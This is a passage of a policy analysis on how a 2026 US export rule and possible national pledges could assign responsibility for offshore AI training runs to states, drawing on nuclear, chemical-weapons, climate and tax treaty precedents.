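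The rule's biggest weakness is probably that customers can hide who they are. The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot protect itself by deliberately not asking. BIS expects data centers to check customers carefully, including for indirect ownership. But a check might find little, as the unnamed developer's Kuala Lumpur company shows, and a provider further down a chain of resellers might see even less. The rule does not rely on the suspended Affiliates Rule, because it depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, whether or not an owner is listed. A developer can still change the result by moving its headquarters out of China, as the company behind Manus did.

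Providers would also need to check how customers use the exemption for recommender systems. If ByteDance rented 36,000 Blackwells for TikTok's recommendations, the provider would have to know that none of them was also training a language model. This would be hard to check because both uses run on the same hardware and ByteDance would control the jobs.

The rule also does not seem to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. Its license requirements apply to exports, movements between foreign countries and transfers within them, and an American company buying a server for a data center in Texas involves none of these. The Institute for Security and Technology described the Remote Access Security Act as covering some foreign access to computing hosted in the United States, so the bill would still add some coverage. Oddly, a Chinese developer may face a license requirement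 in Johor but not in Dallas, although Washington could supervise a US cloud provider more easily.

### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS can defend the rule on the grounds that Congress gave it power over the export, movement and use of controlled items, and that it has restricted particular uses before. But for 17 years BIS told companies that supplying computing power was outside its rules, which weakens its case. The House also passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted it already had enough. Latham & Watkins wrote that many people perceive a gap in BIS's authorities. The rule is easier to defend because it regulates the chip and not the computing service, but a company could still argue that renting time on a stationary machine is not a "transfer" in the ordinary sense.

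A court may not settle the question soon. BIS issued the rule without advance notice or comment, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Johnson reported. That law exempts BIS's export decisions from most ordinary court review of agency actions, so a court is most likely to test the rule when a company contests a penalty. Most companies would rather get a license or drop the customer than fight the agency that approves their chip supply.

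In the rule, BIS also made what Morrison Foerster called "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. BIS may therefore question arrangements that most lawyers thought were lawful, including those of providers who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice.

The rule is hard to enforce abroad. A cluster at the threshold takes up only a small part of a commercial data center, and BIS needs the host government's permission to inspect the site. BIS's main leverage is over governments. It wrote that it would consider consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion", including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status under US export controls. Import restrictions could also hurt exporters outside the data center industry.

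BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The week before, Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump acknowledged tension between the two departments. The officials who now have to process the licenses may know less about the rule's intent than those who wrote it.

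### Reactions at home and abroad

Members of Congress who had pressed for tighter controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said it showed that America was "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The industry had started adjusting before the rule, with Nvidia reportedly limiting cloud companies' Chinese business to 49 percent. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction that this would "definitely hurt business". The US rule is far stricter. A provider with 36,000 Blackwells could have rented nearly half of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit, but can now rent them only about 300 without a license.

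By 5 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that providers or customers had delayed or canceled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines delays and cancellations. Some of the delayed business may return once BIS grants licenses, while canceled contracts may move to providers that check their customers less closely. Moonshot's decision to drop its $150 million Indonesian agreement is a more concrete sign that the rule affected Chinese developers quickly.

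Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major effects on a broad set of industries. It recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites, since BIS could change either one after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

Host governments have reasons both to cooperate and to resist. Malaysia has told data centers to comply with the US rules, but Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The five countries also have a commercial grievance, because American cloud companies can bring chips in under the exemption while local competitors wait for licenses. For Malaysian or Indonesian firms that want to build cloud businesses, this disadvantage may matter more than the loss of Chinese tenants.

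The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026, during a fragile trade truce. Beijing has called earlier US chip controls an abuse of export rules. Washington has already suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a deal with China, so Chinese negotiators have good reason to ask it to suspend this rule too. The administration could do so without Congress, since it issued the interim rule without Congress.

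### An export control, not a pledge

The rule shows that a government can regulate offshore compute by looking at several of the parties involved at once. But its purpose is to keep US chips from strengthening particular countries, so an American, Emirati or French developer can train a model of any size in Malaysia without the rule requiring anyone to report the run, assess the model or slow down. If BIS licensed a Chinese developer to train on 10,000 H100s in Johor, the United States, Malaysia and China would still have promised nothing about the resulting model.

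License applications could still give BIS unusually good information on how much computing power Chinese companies want to rent abroad, and where, but other governments have no right to see it. The information might get worse over time, because the rule gives Chinese developers who train offshore without a license a strong reason to hide that training from every government, including one that only wants to count training runs.

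## Could national pledges combine the three rules without gaps or double counting?

National pledges could combine the three rules by making a state responsible for a training run if any one of them applies, as several treaties already do with similar tests. This closes most gaps but leaves two or three states responsible for many runs, so the pledges would also have to specify which state acts first or which one counts the run.

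The table applies the three rules and chip origin to five training runs. People involved in the first run described it to reporters, and a White House official alleged the second. The other three are runs that the Gulf sites could host.

| Run | Territory | Company nationality | Chip ownership | Chip origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese developer, Malaysia | Malaysia | China, through an offshore parent | Unknown | United States |
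| Moonshot, Thailand (alleged) | Thailand | China | Unknown | United States |
| OpenAI, UAE | UAE | United States | Probably the UAE, perhaps partly the United States | United States |
| Customer of Nebius, Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | Unknown (the Netherlands if Nebius trains a model itself) | Unknown | Unknown, probably the United States |
| Humain's own model, Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | United States |

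Nobody has reported who owned the servers in Malaysia. In the Thai case, a Chinese company owned the chips if Moonshot acquired the servers, but the owner could be from anywhere if Moonshot rented them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the allegation.

Nebius's preliminary agreement gives Nebius data center capacity, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Customers with such agreements often install their own servers, which would make the chips Dutch-owned, but Humain might supply the servers instead. Humain's own training run is the simplest case. Nexithon Technologies reported that a Saudi state fund made Humain a chip loan. The fund might keep title to the chips until Humain repays the loan, but the owner would be Saudi either way.

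Suppose that a state with a pledge counts every run linked to it by territory, company nationality or chip ownership. On the known facts:

- If only the United States had pledged, its pledge would cover OpenAI's run. No pledge would cover Humain's run, and the other three would be covered only if an American company turned out to own the chips or to be Nebius's customer.
- If only China had pledged, its pledge would cover the runs by Moonshot and the unnamed developer. No pledge would cover the runs by OpenAI and Humain, or the Nebius run unless the customer was Chinese.
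- If only the four host states had pledged, their pledges would cover all five runs. If they used the nationality rule alone, they would be certain to cover only Humain's.

The United States could also claim a link to nearly all of the five runs through chip origin, as it does for Chinese customers in its November rule. So far, though, it has used that link to restrict access to chips, not to take on duties.

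### How treaties have joined the tests

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its model for agreements with individual states, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, covers a state's civilian nuclear work on its territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere", so a state cannot avoid inspections by operating a plant abroad.

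With three tests, two states could be responsible for the same uranium, so the model agreement includes rules for transferring responsibility. The full text, posted by the Federation of American Scientists, makes the exporting state responsible until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. The two states agree on the exact point of transfer, and a country that the shipment only passes through takes on no responsibility. The exporter normally gives the IAEA at least two weeks' notice before preparing a large shipment. Small shipments to the same state within three months count together, so an exporter can't avoid giving notice by splitting up a large one.

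Responsibility for a training run is harder to hand from one state to another, because the chips and the developer can be in different countries at the same time. But the finished model does move, so states could make the host responsible until the parameters leave and the home state responsible afterwards, with advance notice of the transfer. The notice requirement would be hard to enforce, because the developer can send the file over a network at any time.

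The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines territory and nationality. OPCW's *Article VII*, on national laws, requires each state to prohibit banned activities by people and companies on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction. Each state must also extend its criminal law to acts committed anywhere by "natural persons, possessing its nationality". Natural persons are human beings, so this second duty does not cover companies. If a training pledge copied this wording, China would be responsible for the four engineers who flew to Malaysia but not necessarily for the company that sent them. To cover the company as well, the pledge would need to add "legal persons" and a test of corporate nationality.

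Overlap causes little trouble in the Chemical Weapons Convention because two states can prohibit the same act without harm. The convention also requires states to give each other legal assistance, and a similar duty for AI would help a home state seeking records from a foreign data center.

A supplier can impose conditions too. The United States and the UAE signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 2009 that took effect that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. In the agreement, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. The Arms Control Association explained that if the UAE goes back on this promise, the United States may stop cooperating and demand the return of what it supplied. The UAE also had to bring a stricter inspection agreement with the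 IAEA into force before the United States would license exports, according to a document posted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

The duty in the 2009 nuclear agreement applies to a territory, but the leverage to enforce it comes from supplying the technology. The United States could attach a similar condition to chip exports, requiring Humain or G42 to report every large run on their sites, whoever ordered it. Critics of the nuclear agreement pointed out that its restriction did not apply to other suppliers, such as France. A condition on Nvidia chips would have the same weakness if a host could buy good chips from China. The remedy would also be weaker than in the nuclear agreement, because returning the chips would not return the models trained on them.

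Climate negotiators did not assign emissions from international shipping and aviation to any country. National greenhouse gas inventories are mostly territorial, but governments list fuel sold for these journeys separately and leave it out of their national totals. In the 1990s they considered assigning the emissions by place of fuel sale, the carrier's nationality, the country of registration or the destination, but could not agree. The separate entry keeps the world total correct because each tonne is counted once. But under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 no country's target included these emissions, and governments left the issue to the UN agencies for shipping and aviation.

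### Every linked state acts

One way to combine the rules is to give every state linked to a run the full duty, as the chemical convention does. To compare this with two other designs, suppose that states have pledged to report runs above 10²⁵ operations, and that the unnamed Chinese developer in Malaysia and OpenAI in the UAE each perform 2 × 10²⁵. (The real Malaysian job was probably smaller.)

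Malaysia would report the first run because the chips were there, and China would report it because the developer was Chinese. The chip owner's state would also report it if it found out about the run. If one of these states failed to report or had never made a pledge, the others would still have to report.

However, someone reading the register could mistake the entries for two runs, because Malaysia would know about the Kuala Lumpur company and perhaps 14 million hours of H100 time, while China would know the parent company and the number of operations. OpenAI's run would also produce at least two entries, from the UAE and the United States, but they would be easy to match because the companies have announced who is involved. Matching entries would not help under a limit on training, because the run would still reduce both states' allowances.

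Governments would need to share little information before reporting, because each would question the party it could reach. To prevent duplicates, the first authority to learn of a training run could assign it a number, which the developer would have to give to its cloud provider and the chip owner. An honest developer could do this easily, but one hiding behind a subsidiary would have good reason to withhold the number, so the system would work worst in the cases where it is most needed.

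### One state acts first and others step in

Under the global minimum tax on large companies, which more than 130 countries backed in 2021, a country where a company pays too little tax can collect the difference first. If it doesn't, the ultimate parent's state can, and after that the other countries where the group operates. A training pledge could use a similar order, starting with the host state, then the home state and finally the chip owner's state.

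For the Malaysian run, China's duty would begin if Malaysia had made no pledge or had not reported the run within, say, 30 days of its start. Only one state would report the run, so it would not be counted twice, and it would go unreported only if every state in the order failed to report it. But China would have to know about the run to notice that Malaysia had not reported it, so it would need to collect records of all its developers' offshore training, which is most of the work of reporting it.

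The UAE would act first on OpenAI's run, but it would depend on OpenAI or Oracle for the number of operations. If the UAE missed the deadline, the United States could require the records from OpenAI directly. The home state has to know whether the host has reported, so it needs access to at least part of the register. If the entries named developers, Malaysia would in effect tell Beijing which Chinese companies were training there.

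A fixed deadline is a better trigger than a test of whether the first state is "unwilling or unable" to act, which is roughly the test the International Criminal Court uses to decide when to take a case. That test would require one government to accuse another of failing to act, and few would do so over a training run.

This design is most useful for supervision, because a developer would answer to one government at a time. States would have to negotiate their order of priority. The United States might insist on supervising OpenAI first, even in Abu Dhabi.

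### One state counts the run and others only report

A third possibility is to separate counting from reporting, as in the climate inventories. If the host state counted the run, Malaysia would add 2 × 10²⁵ operations to its national total. China would list the same run separately under training abroad without adding it to its total, so the sum of the national totals would include the run only once.

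Governments could also check the separate lists against each other. If Chinese developers reported 2 × 10²⁵ operations in Malaysia and Malaysia had counted none, one of the two governments would be missing something. Economists compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports for the same reason, and IAEA inspectors compare shippers' records with receivers'. Governments could compare totals for each pair of countries without naming any developer, though if a country had only one or two large runs, the total would still reveal a good deal about those runs.

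A gap would remain if the counting state had made no pledge. China would list the run, but the run would not count toward any state's limit, like the shipping fuel under the Kyoto Protocol. States could close the gap by agreeing that a run in a country without a pledge counts toward the total of the state that reports it.

Suppose the United States and the UAE had each agreed to limit training to 10²⁷ operations a year. If training counted against the host state's limit, OpenAI could use up the American allowance at home and then rent most of the Emirati one, because the UAE's own developers need so little. Each host could sell its allowance, so the limit on the largest developers would be much looser than it looked. If training counted against the home state's limit, all of OpenAI's training would come out of the American allowance, and the UAE would only report what it hosted. The home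 state is therefore the better choice for a limit, even though a company can move its headquarters.

The best way to combine the rules depends mostly on the type of pledge. Duplicate duties do no harm to a ban, and they do little harm to a reporting pledge if training runs are reliably numbered. Under a supervision pledge, each supervisor needs to know whether it is in charge. A limit works only if exactly one state counts each run.

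### Regulating where a model is sold

If no state linked to the run has made a pledge, a government can still regulate the model when it is offered in that government's market. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based or trained the model. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

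This could cover runs that fall outside every training pledge. Moonshot released Kimi K3 for anyone to download, including people in Europe, and the model probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The Commission could therefore require information about it even though neither China nor Thailand has promised to report anything. OpenAI would have to notify the Commission of a model trained in Abu Dhabi if it planned to sell it in Europe. The unnamed Chinese developer and Humain would have the same duties only if they offered large enough models in the EU.

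A market rule has serious limits as a substitute for a pledge. A developer that uses a model only internally, or sells it only in Asia, has no obligations to the EU. The Act requires providers to document the computing power and time used for training, but not the location of the chips, so the Commission might learn the size of a run without learning which host state failed to detect it. The Commission also has no power to inspect a data center in Johor. The EU can fine a provider that ignores the rules or keep its model off the EU market, but by then the model has already been trained.

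### What AI treaty proposals say about jurisdiction

Most proposals for an AI treaty cover how much training to allow in more detail than whose training it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight and found that only four set thresholds, while the others concentrate on verification. The level at which training becomes illegal ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be illegal under the proposals by Scher and Al Ramiah, and would need a license or monitoring under those by Miotti and Aguirre. Some proposals also regulate cluster speed, starting at 10¹⁷ operations per second in Miotti's and 10¹⁸ in Aguirre's. The threshold in the US remote-access rule, 7.5 × 10¹⁷ at 16-bit precision, falls between them.

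*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Each party would promise not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and to report any run above 10²² before it starts. The draft defines 20 terms but not "jurisdiction". Malaysia clearly has jurisdiction over a cluster in Johor, but states could dispute whether China also has jurisdiction over a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary there, and which state must file the report.

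The omission matters less in this draft than in a looser agreement, because only parties could own or operate large numbers of AI chips. They would have to declare any cluster bigger than 16 H100s to a central technical body and give 14 days' notice before moving the chips. A developer could not escape the treaty by renting chips in a country outside it unless someone had smuggled them there. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), parties would not have to enforce the ban on non-members, but they would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against non-members.

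Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has the clearest wording on jurisdiction. It starts with what a government can do about systems trained within its territory "or by companies headquartered in its territory", with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This combines the territorial and nationality rules and leaves out chip ownership. If the UAE and the United States both adopted this approach, both would regulate an OpenAI run in Abu Dhabi that met the threshold, so they would need one of the designs above to prevent conflicting orders.

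*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to that survey, such international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Assigning runs to states does not require those tools, but checking the states' reports may require them.

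### Sovereignty

Host governments may object that a combined system would put foreign officials in charge of activity on their soil, and under Scher and colleagues' draft they would have good grounds. A training run above 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could finish in about a week, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An Emirati university would therefore need the consent of Washington and Beijing to train a fairly small model in Abu Dhabi.

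Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China will have an outsized say in any workable agreement because most frontier AI development takes place there. That is probably true, but it will not persuade a host country that could stay out of the agreement. The nuclear model is a better answer. States keep their own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA checks those accounts. A state can object to a particular inspector and send its own officials along on visits, though repeated refusals go to the agency's board. A pledge limited to reporting could start with national accounts and leave inspections for later.

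A duty to file a report from Beijing or San Francisco doesn't involve anyone acting on Malaysian or Emirati territory, though home states may still face complaints that they are regulating activity in another country.

### Secrecy

Developers guard their training methods, and governments are reluctant to reveal what they know about rivals. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a report would have to include all training code and data. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of the facility, but the technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. A French developer could fear that the governments of its two strongest competitors would learn its plans.

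A pledge to report training could require much less. The site, the developer, the dates and the number of operations are enough to assign a run to a state and remove duplicates, without revealing how the model works. The nuclear model agreement also limits what inspectors may collect to the minimum they need. It generally bars the IAEA from passing the information to other states, and a state can ask inspectors to examine sensitive designs on its own premises.

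China's fear is more specific, since a report on chips in Johor would help US officials enforce export controls. Under the chemical convention, each state must keep confidential any information it receives in confidence from the OPCW, the organization that runs the convention, and use it only for the convention's purposes. A training pledge could similarly bar governments from using its register in export cases. Compliance would be hard to verify, because an official who had seen an entry could look for the same cluster in satellite images and claim to have found it that way. Reporting only totals for each pair of countries would reduce this risk but would also make missing runs harder to trace.

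### Bargaining power

Small hosts may have to accept whatever the chip supplier demands. The Information reported that Moonshot dropped its Indonesian agreement in the week of the US rule, which shows how much Washington can change without a treaty or a decision by Indonesia. The United States therefore has less reason to trade its influence for a shared system, and a host could end up reporting to the United States while the United States reported nothing.

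The 2009 nuclear agreement between the United States and the UAE suggests that hosts can get something in return. The UAE secured a promise that its terms would be no less favorable than those the United States gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. A similar clause for chips would stop the United States from imposing a reporting duty on the UAE while exempting Saudi Arabia. It would also put the pledge at risk, because one exemption for Saudi Arabia could release the UAE too.

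Large states can also negotiate exemptions from a shared system after others have built it. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from the parts of the global minimum tax that other states would collect as a backup. If a training pledge assigned responsibility to states in the same order, the United States could ask for the same exemption for OpenAI, and the UAE would then be the only state responsible for the Abu Dhabi run.

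Hosts could more easily refuse a supplier's conditions if they could buy chips elsewhere, so suppliers have a reason to agree on common conditions. Nuclear exporters did this after India's 1974 nuclear test, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An agreement on AI chips would eventually have to include both the United States and China, but the United States is currently using its control over chips to hold back Chinese developers.
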